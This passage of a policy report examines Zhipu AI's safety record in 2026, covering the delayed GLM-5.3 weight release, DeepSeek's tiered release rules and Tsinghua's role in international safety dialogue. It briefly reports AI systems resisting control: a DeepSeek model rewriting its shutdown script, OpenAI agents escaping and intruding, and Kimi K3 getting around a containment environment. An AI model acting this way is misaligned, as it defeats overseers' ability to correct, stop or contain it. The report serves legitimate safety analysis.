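The objection is serious for information sharing and whistleblowing but much weaker for risk assessment and safety frameworks. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, the severe dangers that the Seoul Commitments cover, so Zhipu could obey every Chinese regulation without ever testing for them. Zhipu had also promised to publish a safety framework, so the institute wasn't imposing a foreign standard by judging it on that.

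### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, so its grades do not cover Zhipu's most notable safety decision. On 14 August the company announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, Axios reported. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

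The decision to briefly delay an open release is slightly at odds with what Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had been saying. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that he argued in July that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. But a short delay is compatible with that view if defenders use the time well.

Since GLM-5.2, Zhipu had already been searching real software for flaws with more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin. 吕 reports that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and rated 1,097 of the flaws medium or high severity. Some could have caused widespread crashes in Android, Windows or macOS. The partners were reporting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so that developers could fix them.

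This work makes other people's software safer, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 refuses to help an attacker. Repairs also take time. Security researchers commonly give a developer 90 days to repair a flaw, and the GLM-5.3 weights came out only 73 days after GLM-5.2, so many of the flaws were probably still unrepaired.

Zhipu opened the API on 19 August, according to 雷晶's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (2026), and published the weights on the evening of 28 August, IT之家 reported. Zhipu said it had by then spent two extra weeks on a comprehensive safety assessment.

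Zhipu released the weights 14 days after the launch, as it had said it would. TechNode (2026) reported the two-week schedule on 17 August, before most of the testing had been done. Zhipu could have extended the delay if testers had found something serious, but it probably wouldn't have named a date first if it were still deciding whether to publish. The two weeks therefore look more like preparation for a release it had already decided on.

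GLM-5.3's licence added one more condition: an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must undergo a security review if it wants to offer the model to others as a service. GLM-5 had come with the permissive MIT licence. Users may still run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, modify it and use it commercially. The review requirement affects a small number of large cloud companies and does not address misuse by criminals who download the model.

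### How well do the safeguards work?

In July, CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". That finding may not hold for GLM-5.3, which had new post-training.

In an article for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues went further and judged that GLM-5.3 had no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic is a competitor, but the way open-weight models work is a good reason to take its criticism seriously.

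A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters and can also modify it.

ChinaTechNews reports that when Concordia AI evaluated one of DeepSeek's models, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them. GLM-5.3 may behave differently, but any safety result that Zhipu obtained with its filters on would be weak evidence of how a downloaded copy behaves.

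Anthropic's criticism is therefore probably right about determined attackers, though much of it would apply to any open-weight model of similar ability, including an American one. The criticism doesn't show that publishing the weights was a mistake. Open weights let security teams run a strong model on their own machines without sending sensitive code to an outside company, as DeepSeek argues in its policy. This argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can use the same skill to find flaws.

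### GLM-5.4 and the rivals' release policies

With GLM-5.4, Zhipu added an earlier safety check. When subscribers got the model on 23 November, the company said the API would open only after a safety assessment, according to 罗. The API opened nine days later, compared with five days for GLM-5.3. IT之家 reported the price and Zhipu's performance claims that day, but no assessment results.

Zhipu restricted API access to GLM-5.4 at launch, but anyone willing to subscribe could call the model from their own software before the API officially opened. Willison subscribed on launch day and could already do this, because subscribers and ordinary API customers share the same interface.

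Zhipu says it will publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". It had not published them by 5 December, 12 days after the launch, but the wait was still shorter than for GLM-5.3. This time Zhipu has not named a date, which makes it easier to act on what the tests find.

Alibaba's filters stay in place on the Qwen models it offers only through an API, although it probably also has commercial reasons for not releasing those models' weights. It still releases the weights of smaller models, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. If the Concordia AI researcher is right, Moonshot never publicly delayed the weights of a Kimi model for safety reasons before August, even though Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. The AI Safety Index does not cover Moonshot.

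DeepSeek now has the clearest rules of the four. Its 12-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these risks, DeepSeek will compare every new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. The table gives the conditions for releasing weights, as ChinaTechNews and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe them.

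| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

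Under these rules, GLM-5.3 would have been at least L2 for cyberattacks, since CAISI considered it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Zhipu's own CyberGym score for the model was slightly above those of the best US models, which would put it in L3. Its exploit tests would not, so the tier can depend on which test the company picks.

The policy has other weaknesses. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models. The policy had also been public for only two days by 5 December, so it had little or no record of use. Still, outsiders can use it to see what DeepSeek is supposed to check before a release, and Zhipu has published nothing comparable.

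Zhipu's decisions will also affect how DeepSeek's rules work in practice. The lowest tier of those rules covers any model weaker than the strongest open-weight model from any developer. If Zhipu publishes the weights of a model with stronger cyber abilities, DeepSeek can release a more dangerous model than before under its standard procedures.

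## Who speaks for Tsinghua and Zhipu in AI safety dialogue?

Professors from Tsinghua's governance and research institutes do most of the speaking in AI safety dialogue. They helped found the main series of safety meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and Tsinghua hosts the association that deals with foreign AI safety institutes on China's behalf. These professors do not represent Zhipu, whose own leaders signed two international statements in 2024. Zhipu probably still has the strongest record in international safety dialogue among Chinese developers, but most of that record is two years old.

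### The Tsinghua bodies

Outsiders often run together five Tsinghua bodies. Only KEG is the lab from which Zhipu grew.

| Body | Leading figure | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) | Tang Jie, professor of computer science | Technical research, including research behind GLM |
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Xue Lan, dean | Policy research and forums with UN agencies |
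| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Fu Ying, former vice minister of foreign affairs | Security policy; co-hosts safety meetings |
| Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) | Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean and former president of Baidu | Zhang co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety |
| Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) | Andrew Yao, dean | Safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models |

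Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and is also dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a separate research body. Fu Ying's current post at CISS is uncertain because the statements she signs list her without a title.

Some Tsinghua safety research involves people who work on GLM. Tang Jie and Minlie Huang, an adviser on the GLM-5 paper, are authors of SafetyBench, a 2023 test with 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The questions cover everyday harms such as bias, illegal activity and breaches of privacy, so a good score is no evidence that people could keep control of a much more capable model.

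### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on statements about extreme risks. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists everyone who signed the first four statements. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the best-known signatories of the fifth.

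| Meeting | Subject of the statement | Signed for Zhipu | Tsinghua institute leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and policy | Nobody | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Zhang Peng, chief executive | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Tang Jie, chief scientist | Yao, Xue, Fu |
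| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Nobody | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Unknown | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin; others unknown |

Zhang Ya-Qin took part in the Venice meeting, but it is unclear whether he signed. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory, but IDAIS's list does not include him.

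The Beijing statement that Zhang Peng signed is the more demanding of Zhipu's two statements. It recommends prohibiting AI systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, and systems that enable cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction. GLM-5.3 can complete multi-stage cyberattacks in controlled tests, so it comes close to what the statement would prohibit, as do the leading US models.

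Tang signed the Venice statement as both Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor. The statement calls for emergency agreements between states, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways of checking developers' claims.

Zhipu may have taken part in Shanghai without signing the statement. After the meeting, the scientists presented it to senior executives of Chinese technology companies, whom IDAIS does not name. It is even less clear who drafted what, because IDAIS describes each statement as the result of the participants' discussions. The signatures show only that Zhang Peng and Tang endorsed the final text.

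### Where the institutes act as hosts

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to bodies such as UK AISI, though it is a network of existing organisations. It grew out of years of work by policy experts and scientists, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its eight named founders include Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and none is a company.

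Tsinghua is the centre of the network. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the association's address and telephone number are both at the university. The association's official standing is less clear. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, written soon after the launch, reported that the association claimed government backing, but that no official had yet publicly confirmed it. By July 2026, I-AIIG was describing the association as "representing China".

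Zhipu and the institutes have had different roles at the international AI summits. In Seoul in 2024, Zhipu signed the company commitments, while China did not join a plan for a network of national safety institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. In Paris the following year, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and I-AIIG organised the association's official side event, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Fu Ying spoke at another event in the city.

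The institutes were also prominent at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. More than 300 people attended I-AIIG's forum, where Xue moderated the main discussion. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) lists a Huawei vice president among the speakers but nobody from Zhipu.

On the same day, I-AIIG, CISS and IIIS co-hosted a closed-door evening meeting for CnAISDA. Yao opened it, and Xue and Xu Wei, deputy director of IIIS, gave talks. The more than 70 participants included companies, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), which does not name the companies. Zhipu may have attended, and it may have spoken elsewhere at the conference, which is very large.

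On 30 April 2026, Xue also spoke about existential risk at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Yi Zeng and the Montreal researcher David Krueger. None of them represented a company, but much of the expert dialogue between China and the United States is private, so this does not rule out Zhipu's involvement in other talks.

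### China's own safety commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry. In the Carnegie article *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) counts sixteen of them as additions to the companies that had signed in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, so it is almost certainly the seventeenth.

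Singer thinks the Seoul Commitments probably inspired the Chinese commitments, because the two texts are very similar and some of the wording is identical. Both commit companies to looking for severe dangers by attacking their own models (red-teaming), being open about what the models can and cannot do, and setting up internal structures for safety.

The Chinese text has more detailed requirements for the security of data and critical infrastructure, and a specific line on safety measures for open-source releases. The Seoul text focuses on red lines, which Singer suggests may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show its support for AI.

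For Zhipu, the Chinese commitments add something useful on open models but do not replace the thresholds it promised in Seoul. They may still have more influence in China, where a voluntary pledge that the alliance's working groups drafted in 2019 and 2020 helped form the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Is Zhipu unusually engaged?

In 2025 and 2026, the institutes have largely carried on the dialogue while Zhipu has built the models. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, and his institute and Xue's host meetings year after year. Zhipu has no confirmed signature on an IDAIS statement after September 2024. But only Zhipu, not the professors, can make promises about how it will test or release a model, as it did in Seoul.

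Zhipu also compares well with other Chinese developers. It appears twice on the four complete IDAIS lists, while ByteDance and StepFun, a smaller model developer, appear once each, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear. Its early signature in Seoul and reply to the AI Safety Index survey also set it apart.

Other Chinese companies have taken part elsewhere. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange in May, lists a participant from Huawei. Employees of Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Zhipu was clearly the most internationally engaged Chinese developer in 2024. It probably still is, but there is little evidence for the past two years, and signing more statements than its rivals doesn't require much engagement.

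### What the leaders say about AGI

Tang Jie talks openly about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In July 2026 he told staff about a research programme called "Touch High", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) describes the company as putting AGI ahead of quick profits.

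Tang regards recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor, as a critical route to AGI. He has also acknowledged that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

In September Tang described an early version of self-improvement at Zhipu (吕, 2026, *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*). An agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work of getting a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to run on Chinese chips. The job took two weeks and raised throughput, the amount of work the system handles in a given time, by a factor of 3.2. Zhipu's engineers had built several layers of automatic checks on the agent's work. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with checkable results, so each finished job can become training material for the agent's successor. Tang said full self-improvement was still a long way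 off.

Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That is an awkward ambition for a company whose chief executive signed a statement against AI that improves itself autonomously. Whether the model would go against that statement depends on how much people still decide and check, which the phrase doesn't specify. Tang signed only the Venice statement.

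Zhang Peng's own views on catastrophic risk are harder to establish, because the best evidence is the Beijing statement, which is a collective text. He may have made comparable remarks in his own words, but they are hard to find.

Xue and Yao are more specific about the dangers. On Capitol Hill, Xue and the other speakers said AI could plausibly become uncontrollable if governments do nothing. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that he proposed "safe zones" in which US and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and risk monitoring. He also defended China's approach to regulation, which starts with broad principles and adds narrower rules as the technology develops.

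At the CnAISDA meeting in July, Yao named misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the three main categories of risk. He argued that safety depends on openness, by which he meant open test methods, shared standards and reproducible results. This sounds like Tang's position but differs in an important way, because a developer could accept all of it and still keep a dangerous model's weights private.

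### The debate over open weights

Tang made his case for open models in July 2026, while the Chinese government was considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Officials had discussed the limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government's aims included protecting national security and keeping control of valuable technology. Tang also had a commercial reason to favour openness, since open models had won Zhipu much of its foreign following.

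Officials who want to keep technology in China could limit foreign access even to a harmless model. Safety is a separate reason to restrict a model, because a dangerous one can also do damage in China. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might eventually find open models with advanced cyber and biological abilities too dangerous to release.

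The IDAIS London statement of April 2026, which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, takes up that safety argument. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability at which a model would be tested and its release delayed, and to write those levels into a legal agreement. They consider delay especially important for open weights because nobody can recall them after release. Zhipu followed part of this advice when it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August, though it set the terms alone.

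To reduce biological risks, the statement recommends removing the most hazardous material from a model's pre-training data. Someone who modifies a downloaded model can remove its refusals more easily than add knowledge it never acquired. The signatories say filtering could slow the spread of dangerous abilities but would not be enough by itself in the long run.

Defenders of open models can cite GLM-5.2 as a practical example. The Straits Times (2026) reports, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Hugging Face used the model to investigate a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, after more restricted US models were less useful. It also describes a counterexample from August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a UK AISI test environment meant to contain it.

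China's leadership has not chosen between the two sides. At the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, and also for AI to "always remain under human control". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads the speech as a commitment to both goals, with the balance still undecided.

In October, a proposal for new export controls renewed fears of a ban. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the government was showing it could cut off access but was not yet doing so. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that a rapid "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but did not call for slower development.

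Under DeepSeek's December policy, approval to run a model as an online service no longer covers the release of its weights, which is one way to combine openness with control. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of CnAISDA's founders. Some of the research institutes' thinking has therefore reached published rules at DeepSeek, but not yet at Zhipu.
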